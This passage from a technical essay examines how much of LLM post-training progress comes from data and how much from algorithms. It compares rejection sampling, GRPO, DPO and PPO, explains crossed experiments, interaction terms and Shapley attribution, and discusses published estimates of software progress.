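In a further experiment, Chaudhry tested whether newer rollouts would help by running three rounds of rejection sampling on the curated prompts. In the second and third rounds, the newly trained model generated the answers. This added 3.2 points, or about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. The other 7.7 points could come from learning from failures, comparing answers within a group, using new rollouts at all 300 steps, a higher learning rate, or more rollouts. The 30% isn't a clean estimate of the value of newer answers, because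 the three-round version also made more updates and used more examples.

These results come from one synthetic task and one 4-billion-parameter model, trained with low-rank adapters and three seeds. Single-round rejection sampling barely improved on the base model, so a better version might have closed much of the gap. GRPO's longer answers ran into the length limit more often, but on the main test GRPO still led by at least 6 points when Chaudhry counted every unfinished answer from rejection sampling as right and every one from GRPO as wrong. On the harder test, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers were unfinished, too many for a reliable comparison.

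### Does rejection sampling catch up with fresh rollouts?

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap when the current model kept supplying new answers. Their paper, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, studied RAFT, which repeats rejection sampling throughout training. In each iteration, the current model gave four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems and was then trained on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The table gives the average score on three mathematics tests. REINFORCE here is a simple RL method that makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, without comparing them with the group's average.

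| Method | Trains on wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Only from mixed groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, GRPO led RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model. This doesn't contradict Chaudhry's gap of 8 to 11 points, because the settings differ. Xiong and colleagues used new answers in every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry used a fixed set of answers to at most 100 problems. In Chaudhry's setting, rejection sampling trains on the same solutions repeatedly.

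*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tests the effect of fresh answers more directly, in work on making correct answers shorter. In both versions of the method, the model wrote eight answers per question and was trained on the correct ones below a length limit. One version took new answers from the current model at every step, and the other collected enough for 50 steps at a time. The paper concludes that fresh answers, more than the choice of objective or reward, explain why both this method and RL work. But the model was trained to be concise, so fresh answers might matter more or less when the aim is to solve harder problems.

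Fresh answers might help partly because a model's own partial answers affect what it writes next. Zhao and colleagues point out that on-policy learning trains a model on the situations it reaches. A model that learns only from a teacher's solutions may get little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. As the model changes, its old answers resemble what it would write now less and less.

Fresh rollouts are training data, but no team could have collected them before the run because they depend on each earlier update. So it makes sense to count frequent resampling as part of the algorithm, even if its whole benefit comes from the answers it produces.

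### How much does filtering explain?

Xiong and colleagues also trained REINFORCE with different kinds of prompts removed. Removing prompts whose answers were all wrong helped most, removing those whose answers were all correct did little, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts whose answers are all wrong.

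One of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. Subtracting the group's average already gives zero weight to a group whose answers are all wrong, yet adding only this step to REINFORCE did not improve its reward. Even if filtering explains GRPO's lead over REINFORCE, it can't explain a lead over rejection sampling in the same way, since rejection sampling never trains on wrong answers.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, studied models that take images as well as text. They propose that RL does better than SFT on unfamiliar data because it concentrates on examples of medium difficulty. They sorted images by whether the model got all (easy), some (medium) or none (hard) of eight attempts right, and ran SFT on each group separately. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on the hard images raised accuracy on familiar kinds of pictures by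 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic versions of the same objects. Training on the medium images raised accuracy by a similar amount on the familiar pictures and slightly on the artistic versions.

They then compared GRPO with SFT on filtered data. The scores are averages over four tests with unfamiliar data.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 56.5 | 57.6 |
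| GRPO on everything | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 62.1 |

This is good evidence that changing the data can give SFT an advantage at least as large as GRPO's on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that GRPO's advantage comes from filtering, because Lu and colleagues did not run GRPO without its filter. The best version of SFT also kept the easy examples, which GRPO largely ignores.

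Differences in what each filter removed mostly explain the apparent conflict with Chaudhry's result. In the image experiments, SFT used labels from the dataset, so it trained on correct labels for images the model always got wrong, and removing those examples helped. Rejection sampling has almost no such examples to remove, since it trains only on answers the model produced itself.

Lu and colleagues also tried rejection sampling on reasoning problems with images, and it did about as well as GRPO (47.6% against 48.1% for the smaller model and 53.2% against 53.1% for the larger). SFT on medium problems beat both, but its answers came from a larger teacher model, so that result is weak evidence about filtering alone. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also finds that SFT can generalize as well as RL if it has enough data from a suitable source.

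### Learning from failed rollouts

The sources disagree more seriously about how much a model learns from its wrong answers. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that with right-or-wrong grading, GRPO is close to a repeated form of SFT that raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. They built a version that does this with equal weights and also compared versions that used only correct or only failed answers:

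| Training | GSM8K, 1.5B model | Countdown, 0.5B model | Countdown, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 75.0 | 44.0 | 53.6 |
| Failed answers only | 76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, equal weights | 76.4 | 37.9 | 65.9 |
| GRPO | 78.2 | 37.7 | 71.4 |

Samineni and colleagues conclude that the version trained on both correct and failed answers performs about as well as GRPO. This fits most of their results, though GRPO led by 5.5 points on Countdown with the larger model. Adding failed answers raised that model's score by 12.3 points but lowered the smaller model's by 6.2. The theoretical argument also depends on using "SFT" for a method that trains the model against wrong answers, which ordinary SFT doesn't do.

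Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, show another way for supervised learning to use failures. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $r$, its answers are a mixture of a right-answer distribution $\pi^+$ and a wrong-answer distribution $\pi^-$:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}=r\,\pi^+ +(1-r)\,\pi^-$$

The old model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and its success rate $r$ are known, so any proposed $\pi^+$ also determines $\pi^-$. Fitting $\pi^-$ to the failed answers therefore improves the estimate of $\pi^+$, the model the team wants. With suitable weights on the prompts, the update is identical to GRPO's as long as the current model wrote the rollouts. In experiments with 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the method matched or beat GRPO. The paper attributes most of the gap between rejection sampling and RL to the failed answers that rejection sampling discards.

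This conflicts with the tiny gap between RAFT++ and GRPO, since both comparisons use fresh rollouts on mathematics problems. The length of training may explain part of the difference. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ learned faster at first, slowed after about 100 iterations, and eventually fell behind GRPO. Its answers had become much less varied, which left it with fewer new solutions to learn from. Failed rollouts may therefore become more valuable as training continues.

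Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that training only on a model's wrong answers can be enough. They trained Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model scored 94.0% on the MATH test when trained only on its wrong answers, and 93.9% when trained with GRPO. In a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training only on correct answers improved first-attempt accuracy, but when given more than eight attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

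Yet in experiments by Samineni and colleagues, training only on failures gave a score of zero on Countdown. Zhu and colleagues' explanation of how failures help suggests why. Lowering the probability of a wrong token spreads that probability over the alternatives, in proportion to their existing probabilities. This helps if the likely alternatives include the right answer, but a model that almost never solves a problem may only move from one wrong answer to another.

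A failed answer can also contain useful work. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a model fine-tuned on 19,000 reasoning traces with wrong final answers scored only 5 to 10 points below one trained on traces with right answers to the same prompts. GRPO lowers the probability of the sound steps in a failed answer along with the flawed ones, so a method that could tell them apart might improve the model more with the same rollouts.

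### Classifying the borderline cases

Researchers disagree about whether methods that select or create training material count as data or as part of the algorithm. Khatri and colleagues, for example, list curriculum and filtering among ScaleRL's algorithmic choices. A workable rule is to count a change as data if a team could finish it before training and hand it over as a fixed set of environments or examples, and as part of the algorithm if it depends on what the model does during the run.

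| Item | Classification and reason | Hold fixed to measure it as data | Hold fixed to measure it as algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Data if the team sets the order in advance; algorithm if the order responds to the model | Update rule and rollout budget | Prompt pool, grader and rollout budget |
| Dropping zero-variance prompts | Algorithm, because the choice depends on current rollouts | Update rule, with prompts removed once before training | Prompt pool and all rollouts generated, including discarded ones |
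| Rejection sampling | Algorithm, because it is a way of using rollouts | SFT loss and settings, with only the saved answers changed | Prompts, grader and rollout budget |
| Reward design | Data, because the grader belongs to the environment | Prompts and update rule | The grader's scores, with only their conversion into weights changed |
| Synthetic-data pipeline | Data, because it can finish before training | Update rule and training budget | Source material and generator, with only the rule for requesting new problems changed |
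| Self-play, in which a model creates its own tasks or opponents | Algorithm, because the tasks change with the model | Update rule, with a new model trained on the saved tasks | Starting model, initial tasks and grader |

Changing the reward is a data change that can alter what the algorithm filters out. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the exact words, a model that started with a success rate of about 3.5% learned the task, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. A reward for getting closer to the quotation can teach even a model that almost never produces it, because wrong answers then receive different scores and a group of all wrong answers no longer has zero advantage.

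The best selection rule can also depend on how long training lasts. *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that medium-difficulty prompts gave the fastest early progress, while including some harder ones led to better final performance. A short experiment could therefore favor a filter that leads to worse final performance in a longer run.

Some methods decide how many rollouts each prompt should get. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) does this for RAFT and finds that the approach also improves RL methods. The improvement is an algorithmic gain if the prompts and the total rollout budget stay fixed, even though the method changes which answers the model trains on.

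A selection rule may also bring in new data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) modified PPO to discard any rollout whose gradient points away from the gradient on a set of good reference solutions. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.6 points over ordinary PPO across five models. The filter is an algorithm, but it relies on reference solutions that ordinary PPO's updates did not use. A fairer comparison would give PPO the same solutions as extra training examples.

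To test how much of a gain comes from prompt selection, a team can save the prompts that an adaptive algorithm selects and then use a simpler algorithm to train a new copy of the starting model on the same prompts in the same order. The new copy generates its own answers during training. If it does as well as the original trained model, the selected prompts were enough to produce the gain. If it does worse, the result is harder to interpret, because the new copy may have learned at a different pace and needed different prompts.

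## How can a gain be divided when both changed?

Most new recipes change the data and the algorithm together. The gains from each change, measured separately, may not add up to the joint gain, because some data help more under one algorithm than under another.

A crossed design deals with this by training a model on every dataset with every algorithm. The smallest version has two of each, which gives four scores:

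| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | $y_{00}$ | $y_{01}$ |
| New data | $y_{10}$ | $y_{11}$ |

The interaction is the part of the joint gain that appears only when both changes are made:

$$I=y_{11}-y_{10}-y_{01}+y_{00}$$

If $I$ is zero, the gain is the sum of a data part and an algorithm part. If it is positive, the two changes reinforce each other. If it is negative, their effects overlap, perhaps because both changes repair the same weakness.

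### Five preference datasets under DPO and PPO

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provided an early example of this design in post-training with *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, a Llama 2 model that had already been through SFT, and tested each trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The scores below are averages over the categories.

The first experiment kept DPO fixed and compared 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of one dataset separately. The starting model scored 56.8%. After training, scores ranged from 51.5% with votes from the public website Chatbot Arena to 61.0% with UltraFeedback, a set of model-written answers. Most of the drop with Chatbot Arena came from safety, where the score fell from 91.8% to 58.1%.

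Dataset size was a poor guide to quality. HelpSteer, with 9,270 examples, gave 58.0%, and HH-RLHF, with 158,530, gave 58.1%. The two versions of UltraFeedback had the same number of examples but ranked the answers differently. Ranking by the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness gave 61.0%, while ranking by a single overall rating gave 60.3%.

Ivison and colleagues then trained models on five of the datasets with both DPO and PPO. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples, but Chatbot Arena had only 20,465. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the preference pairs that DPO used, and the language model wrote new answers to the prompts in those pairs.

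| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO did better on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The best dataset beat the worst by 6.3 points under either algorithm. Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference data matter most, followed by the algorithm, then the quality of the reward model, and finally the prompts used in PPO.

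With Nectar, PPO's average lead over DPO was 0.3 points, but the gap varied widely by skill. PPO scored 6.6 points higher in coding and 5.4 higher in reasoning, but 8.0 lower in truthfulness.

### Why the order of the changes matters

Suppose a team moves from Nectar with DPO (58.4%) to UltraFeedback with PPO (62.2%), a gain of 3.8 points. The team could divide the gain by making the changes one at a time and crediting each with the improvement it brings, but the split depends on which change comes first.

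| Method | Credit to data | Credit to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Change the data first | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Change the algorithm first | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Average of the two orders | 3.05 | 0.75 |

Changing the data to UltraFeedback first raises the score from 58.4% to 61.0%, and changing the algorithm to PPO then adds 1.2 points. Changing the algorithm first raises the score only to 58.7%, and changing the data then adds 3.5 points. Both divisions use correct measurements and add up to 3.8 points. They differ because the two changes interact, and each division credits the 0.9-point interaction entirely to the second change. Data can therefore be credited with 68% to 92% of the gain.

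The same problem arises wherever several inputs change at once. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which concerns financial forecasts, recommends averaging each input's contribution over all possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the proceeds of cooperation. For two factors, the data's share is

$$\phi_{\text{data}}=\frac{(y_{10}-y_{00})+(y_{11}-y_{01})}{2}$$

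and the algorithm's share has the same form, with the roles reversed. This gives the 3.05 and 0.75 in the table, or about 80% for data. It amounts to splitting the interaction equally. With three factors there are six orders to average, and with four there are 24.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used this method to divide progress in image classification among better algorithms, more compute and more training images. They defend the average by arguing that the shares add up to the whole gain, that it treats the factors symmetrically, and that no other rule has all of its desirable properties.

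Their shares depended heavily on which models they compared. Algorithms received 70.6% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 24.9% for the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L. Repeating the calculation in log-odds, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, changed the algorithms' share by at most 1.4 percentage points. In the Nectar example, data's share is about 80% on either scale.

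Erdil and Besiroglu used a formula fitted to existing models to predict the accuracy of the missing combinations, such as an old algorithm with modern amounts of compute, rather than training them. A Shapley calculation can therefore appear to rest on more experiments than it does. The crossed table from Ivison and colleagues avoids this problem because they trained all four models in the example.

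Even with all four scores, the Shapley average divides credit but doesn't predict what a team would gain. In these experiments, PPO added 0.3 points with Nectar and 1.2 with UltraFeedback, so no team would have gained the average of 0.75. A developer choosing what to do next needs the figure for its own starting point. The average is more useful for a historical account, where there is no reason to prefer one order of the two changes over the other.

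### Splitting the variance of a whole table

A larger table allows a different calculation, which asks how much of the variation among all the scores goes with the dataset and how much with the algorithm. If $\bar y_d$ is the average for a dataset, $\bar y_a$ the average for an algorithm, and $\bar y$ the average of all ten scores, then

$$\sum_{d,a}(y_{da}-\bar y)^2=2\sum_d(\bar y_d-\bar y)^2+5\sum_a(\bar y_a-\bar y)^2+\sum_{d,a}(y_{da}-\bar y_d-\bar y_a+\bar y)^2$$

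The three terms on the right are the data effect, the algorithm effect and the interaction. The factors 2 and 5 appear because each dataset is used with two algorithms and each algorithm with five datasets. For the ten averages above, the terms are 43.1, 1.2 and 0.5, so data account for about 96% of the variance, the algorithm for 3% and the interaction for 1%.

A typical dataset moved the score about six times as far from the average as a typical algorithm did. Variance squares these distances, which exaggerates the larger effect and raises the ratio to about 37. Reading the result as "preference training is 96% data" would therefore overstate the effect of data.

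The choice of datasets affects the split even more. Ivison and colleagues picked the best dataset from each type of source, the second-best overall, and a popular one that had done badly. Data's share is smaller if the table includes only StackExchange and HH-RLHF, whose scores are closer together. It is also smaller in the full table if the coding or reasoning score is used instead of the overall average.

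| What is in the table | Score | Data | Algorithm | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five preference datasets, DPO and PPO | Overall average | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| StackExchange and HH-RLHF, DPO and PPO | Overall average | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Five preference datasets, DPO and PPO | Coding | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| Five preference datasets, DPO and PPO | Reasoning | 52% | 12% | 35% |
| Three sets of counting puzzles, rejection sampling and GRPO | Accuracy on test puzzles | 11% | 88% | 1% |

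The last row uses the results of *Is it RL or Data?* and nearly reverses the first. The two rows don't contradict each other, because the studies compared different kinds of alternatives. Chaudhry's three prompt sets differed only in difficulty, while the two methods used rollouts very differently. Ivison and colleagues compared datasets that different groups had made for different purposes, under two algorithms that both learned from the same preferences. A share of variance depends on the alternatives compared, so it shows how much data matter in general only if those alternatives represent the choices developers really face.

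The shares also depend on how the interaction is assigned. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares language models in different harnesses (the software that lets a model act as an agent), defines the harness's share as its own effect plus the whole interaction. If the whole interaction in the coding row were likewise assigned to the algorithm, the algorithm's share would rise from 37% to 57%, making it larger than the data's share.

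*MedicalHarness* also runs every combination with several seeds, so it can separate a fourth component, the variation between runs. Ivison and colleagues report one score per combination, so their interaction includes any random variation from training, and the 20% and 35% in the coding and reasoning rows may be partly noise. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own five-by-five table.

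Chaudhry trained three seeds per combination. Given how much those seeds varied, chance alone would be expected to produce an interaction term about one and a half times as large as the observed one. The puzzle results therefore provide no evidence that the better data suited one method more than the other, though a modest effect could easily go undetected with only three seeds.

### What happened to PPO's lead

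Later studies have made the algorithm half of the result from Ivison and colleagues look less settled. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which used newer data, PPO's average score was about the same as DPO's or slightly lower. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (groups of processors), while DPO took about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in node-hours. *Tulu 3* notes that more tuning might have improved PPO. Still, a 0.7-point lead at equal labelled data would be hard to call an efficiency gain if it required 14 times the node-hours.

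Spangher and colleagues did much more tuning. For every algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings on two tasks: summarizing posts, and giving helpful and harmless answers. DPO, the similar method IPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, and training on the best of several answers ranked near the top, but PPO did not. They criticize the earlier comparisons of DPO and PPO for exploring too few settings. But their models had only 2 billion parameters, and the model that judged the answers was correct about 70% of the time.

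Their version of DPO also differed from the one in the crossed table because it collected new preferences during training. The original comparison changes several things at once, because PPO has a different loss, a separate reward model, and fresh answers from the current model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of fresh answers from the effect of the loss. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO, and the experiments varied how often the latest version of the model replaced the one writing the answers. The table gives accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges answers to general requests.

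| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, all answers from the original model | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, answering model replaced every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, answering model replaced at every update | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, answering model replaced at every update | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Fresh answers raised DPO's score by 5.0 points in mathematics and 29.9 points on AlpacaEval. With equally fresh answers, switching from DPO to GRPO made little difference in mathematics and lowered the AlpacaEval score. Much of PPO's advantage over ordinary DPO may therefore come from which model writes the answers, though Lanchantin and colleagues did not test PPO itself. In mathematics, replacing the answering model every 100 updates worked as well as replacing it after every update.

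*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows mathematically that, given unlimited data, RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum if both the language model and the reward model can represent the ideal solution. If the language model can't, RLHF still finds the best policy the model can represent, but DPO may not, even when it trains on answers generated online. This is one reason to expect PPO's lead to vary with the base model.

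Other studies give more support to the data half of the result. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO fixed and selected examples from public preference datasets by their quality and reward scores. The resulting mixture was smaller than some of the individual datasets and outperformed them. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) found that its data mixture beat two well-known alternatives under both SFT and DPO, which is limited evidence that a dataset's advantage can persist when the training method changes.

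This also affects the 96% figure. If the table had compared DPO on old answers with DPO on fresh ones, the algorithm column might have varied far more, which would have reduced the share credited to data.

### Seven recipes and seven text collections

The most complete crossed experiment, published in September 2026, covers pretraining, so its results don't directly measure post-training gains. It used one openly published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include changes to the network, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. The collections range from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which used a trained classifier to select text.

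They trained all 49 combinations at one compute budget and a selection of them at four others, up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They adjusted model size to suit each budget and tuned the learning rate. Because the training text varied, they couldn't fairly compare the models on how well each predicted any one text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

At the largest budget, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 had a compute multiplier of 12.0, and the improvement in model recipes had one of 3.7. Dividing one by the other gives 3.24, which makes data sound more than three times as important. But multipliers combine by multiplication, so the natural way to divide them is in logarithms:

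$$\frac{\ln 12.0}{\ln 12.0+\ln 3.7}=\frac{2.48}{2.48+1.31}\approx 65.5\%$$

On this scale, data contributed a little under twice as much as the model recipes. The ratio of 3.24 between the multipliers is calculated correctly, but it doesn't show how much of the total gain came from each. If the multipliers had been 120 and 37, the ratio would still have been 3.24, but data's share of the logarithmic gain would have fallen to 57%.

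The researchers also conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variance among the 49 scores. The remaining 12% contains both interaction and noise, which they can't separate because they trained each combination only once.

The overlap looks larger when measured by the multipliers. If the two gains were independent in compute terms, their combined multiplier would be about $12.0\times3.7=44$. The measured joint improvement was a factor of 1.57 per year, or $1.57^6\approx15$ over six years, which is only about a third as large.

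Noise could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The reported error range for the yearly rate, 1.49 to 1.65, corresponds to a six-year multiplier between 11 and 20. The separate multipliers are uncertain too. If all the errors are independent, the difference is a little over two standard deviations, though the researchers say the true uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than their error bars.

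The 88% and the missing factor of three can both be right, because test scores and compute are different scales, and gains that add up on one need not multiply on the other. Suppose better data and a better recipe each add 2 points at every compute budget, and that cutting compute tenfold costs 2 points while cutting it twentyfold costs 4. Each improvement alone then has a compute multiplier of 10. Together they add 4 points, so they don't interact in the scores, but their joint multiplier is 20 rather than 10 × 10 = 100.

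The 88% also describes the whole table, while the joint multiplier compares only two of its corners. An interaction that matters mainly for the newest recipe on the newest data would add little to the variance across all 49 scores. The 88% is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an additive model of a seven-by-seven table has enough parameters to explain about 25% of the variance in pure noise.

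"Nearly independent" is therefore a fair description of the scores but not of the compute savings. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 to estimate total progress gives an answer three times too high.

The overlap also brings back the problem of order. If both separate multipliers start from the 2019 combination, the joint multiplier of 15 divides as follows:

| Method | Data multiplier | Model multiplier | Data's share in logarithms |
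|---|---|---|---|
| Change the data first | 12.0 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Change the model recipe first | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Shapley average in logarithms | 7.0 | 2.1 | 72% |

Data account for a larger share of the gain than the algorithm does in every row, but the margin ranges from slight to overwhelming. The conclusion that data contributed more is therefore much safer than any particular percentage.

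The experiment was also tiny by current standards. The researchers point out that careful text selection may matter less for large models, and that much work on model recipes made large-scale training possible. An experiment with small models does not measure that benefit. The result here too depends on which datasets are chosen as representatives. The Pile, a diverse collection that includes legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText on these tests.

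### What a post-training version would need

A post-training version would train the same base models on datasets and environments from several years, using algorithms from several years. The first difficulty is that many of these combinations can't be run. Any pretraining recipe can use any text, but SFT, DPO and GRPO each need a different kind of data. *Fixing It in Post* gives this as a reason for limiting its main comparison to SFT, and *When Data is the Algorithm* warns that methods for selecting SFT data may not suit DPO.

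The results of Ivison and colleagues already have such a gap. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average score from 62.2% to 62.8%, and its score on school mathematics problems from 53% to 58%. DPO in its usual form has no reward model to replace, so there was no matching result for DPO. One solution is to have the reward model choose the pairs for DPO, as Lanchantin and colleagues did. More generally, each year's data could consist of prompts and graders, with a fixed rule for turning them into example answers, pairs or RL tasks. The choice of rule would affect the result, so the experiment should try more than one.

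It would also need many repeated runs, especially to measure the interaction. In a two-by-two table with $n$ seeds per combination, where scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}(\text{average data effect})=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad \text{SE}(I)=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

Measuring the interaction as precisely as the data effect takes four times as many runs. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, about what Chaudhry found for rejection sampling, it would take about 20 seeds per combination for the 0.9-point interaction in the Nectar example to be two standard errors from zero.

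*DataFlex-RL* (2026) shows that replication on nearly this scale is possible. It compared 13 configurations for choosing, weighting or mixing training prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, with 12 seeds each. Ordinary GRPO with uniformly chosen prompts raised the average score by 7.8 points, so the model had plenty of room to improve, but the more elaborate methods brought no clear further gain. However, all 156 runs used the same RL algorithm.

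The table also needs a third dimension for the base model. When Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training set, the average score of their Llama 2 model fell only from 62.8% to 62.4%, but that of a Llama 3 model fell from 65.8% to 58.9%. Li's results suggest that the ranking of algorithms may also change with model size.

Finally, compute multipliers require whole curves of score against compute, with equal tuning for every combination and a compute budget that includes generating answers. RL makes this easier because one long run, tested regularly, can supply a whole curve. But at the 16,000 GPU-hours that Khatri and colleagues used for each of their longer runs, a seven-by-seven table with one seed would take 784,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice as much as their whole study used. A three-by-three table with five seeds would take 720,000.

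Shorter runs of 4,000 GPU-hours would reduce the three-by-three table's total to 180,000 GPU-hours for one base model, but could miss differences that appear late in training. With that much compute, a team could get a reasonable estimate of the average data and algorithm effects at one scale, and a rough estimate of the interaction between them.

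## Why do published estimates of progress not separate the two?

A full crossed experiment costs more than most research groups can afford, so people who estimate the speed of AI progress usually study existing models. For each model, they record the release date, an estimate of the training compute, and a measure of capability, such as an average over several benchmarks. They then calculate how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same score. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a web page that tracks such estimates, counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together in this reduction.

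### How the estimates work

The simplest method is to pick a level of capability and draw a line through the models that reached it with the least compute. If the first model to reach the level used 100 units of compute and another reached it a year later with 10, software progress was 10× per year.

Estimating progress from a single pair of models can give a badly distorted result. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, per year. More likely, OpenAI already had more efficient software than xAI.

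The other common method fits an equation to all the models at once. A simple version is

$$S_i=a+k\log_{10}C_i+g\,t_i+e_i$$

where $S_i$ is a model's score, $C_i$ its training compute, $t_i$ its release date in years, and $e_i$ the error. The constant $k$ is the number of points that ten times more compute adds, and $g$ is the number of points by which models improve each year at equal compute. The compute needed for a given score then falls by a factor of $10^{g/k}$ per year. If $k$ is 10 and $g$ is 6, the factor is $10^{0.6}$, or about 4.

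The equation has no term for data quality. Suppose better data add $g_D$ points a year and better algorithms add $g_A$. Both raise the scores of newer models at equal compute, so the fit recovers only their sum:

$$g=g_D+g_A$$

If $g$ is 6, data may have contributed 5 points and algorithms 1, or the other way round. Both splits fit the scores equally well, and adding more models gives a more precise estimate of the sum but doesn't show how to split it. A separate term for data quality would help only if researchers could measure data quality, and if it differed between models released at about the same time. Developers rarely publish enough about their data for researchers to measure its quality.

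These estimates count more text as compute, because doubling the training tokens for a model of a given size doubles the compute. They count better text as software progress. If a team throws away the worse half of its web pages and trains twice on the rest, compute stays the same and the whole improvement is counted in $g$.

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI guide to these estimates, and his coauthors tried to divide software progress into more efficient use of data and more efficient use of parameters. Most of it seemed to come from data efficiency, but Ho considers this weak evidence because the uncertainty was very large and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Even a precise result would not isolate data quality, since better data and better training methods can both reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

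The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Ho made this assumption in his own work and now calls it clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the assumption could bias the estimates in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than Ho's estimate.

### Missing post-training compute

Developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so databases of models mostly record pretraining compute. This can make extra compute look like better software. Suppose two models each used 10 units of compute for pretraining, the newer one used another 10 for RL, and the old recipe would reach the newer model's score with 20 units. The software has not improved, but an estimate based on a database that lists 10 units for each model would give a compute multiplier of 2.

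The effect of leaving out post-training compute depends on the developer. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) estimates that Google's post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro probably took less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining. Leaving it out changes little for that model. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI relied much more on scaling up RL. If post-training takes a growing share of compute, more is left out for later models, and the equation counts that increase as yearly progress.

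Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which measures of training compute leave out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that greater inference compute, heavier use of RL and the production of reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months, around the time that capabilities began to improve faster. Because of this overlap, we can't use release dates to separate their effects.

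### The published figures

Ho collected estimates of progress for Epoch AI, most of which concern pretraining. Their error ranges together run from about 1.1× to 300× per year, and most of the central estimates are between 3× and 20×. Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is about 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. He presents this as a personal judgment that might change from day to day.

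Ho lists only three figures for post-training alone, from Davidson and colleagues (2023), Ho and Berg (2025), and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety rules.

| Source | Estimated gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Usually 5 to 30 times for one technique | Rough calculations |
| Ho and Berg | About 10 times for early reasoning models | Trends in benchmark scores against compute |
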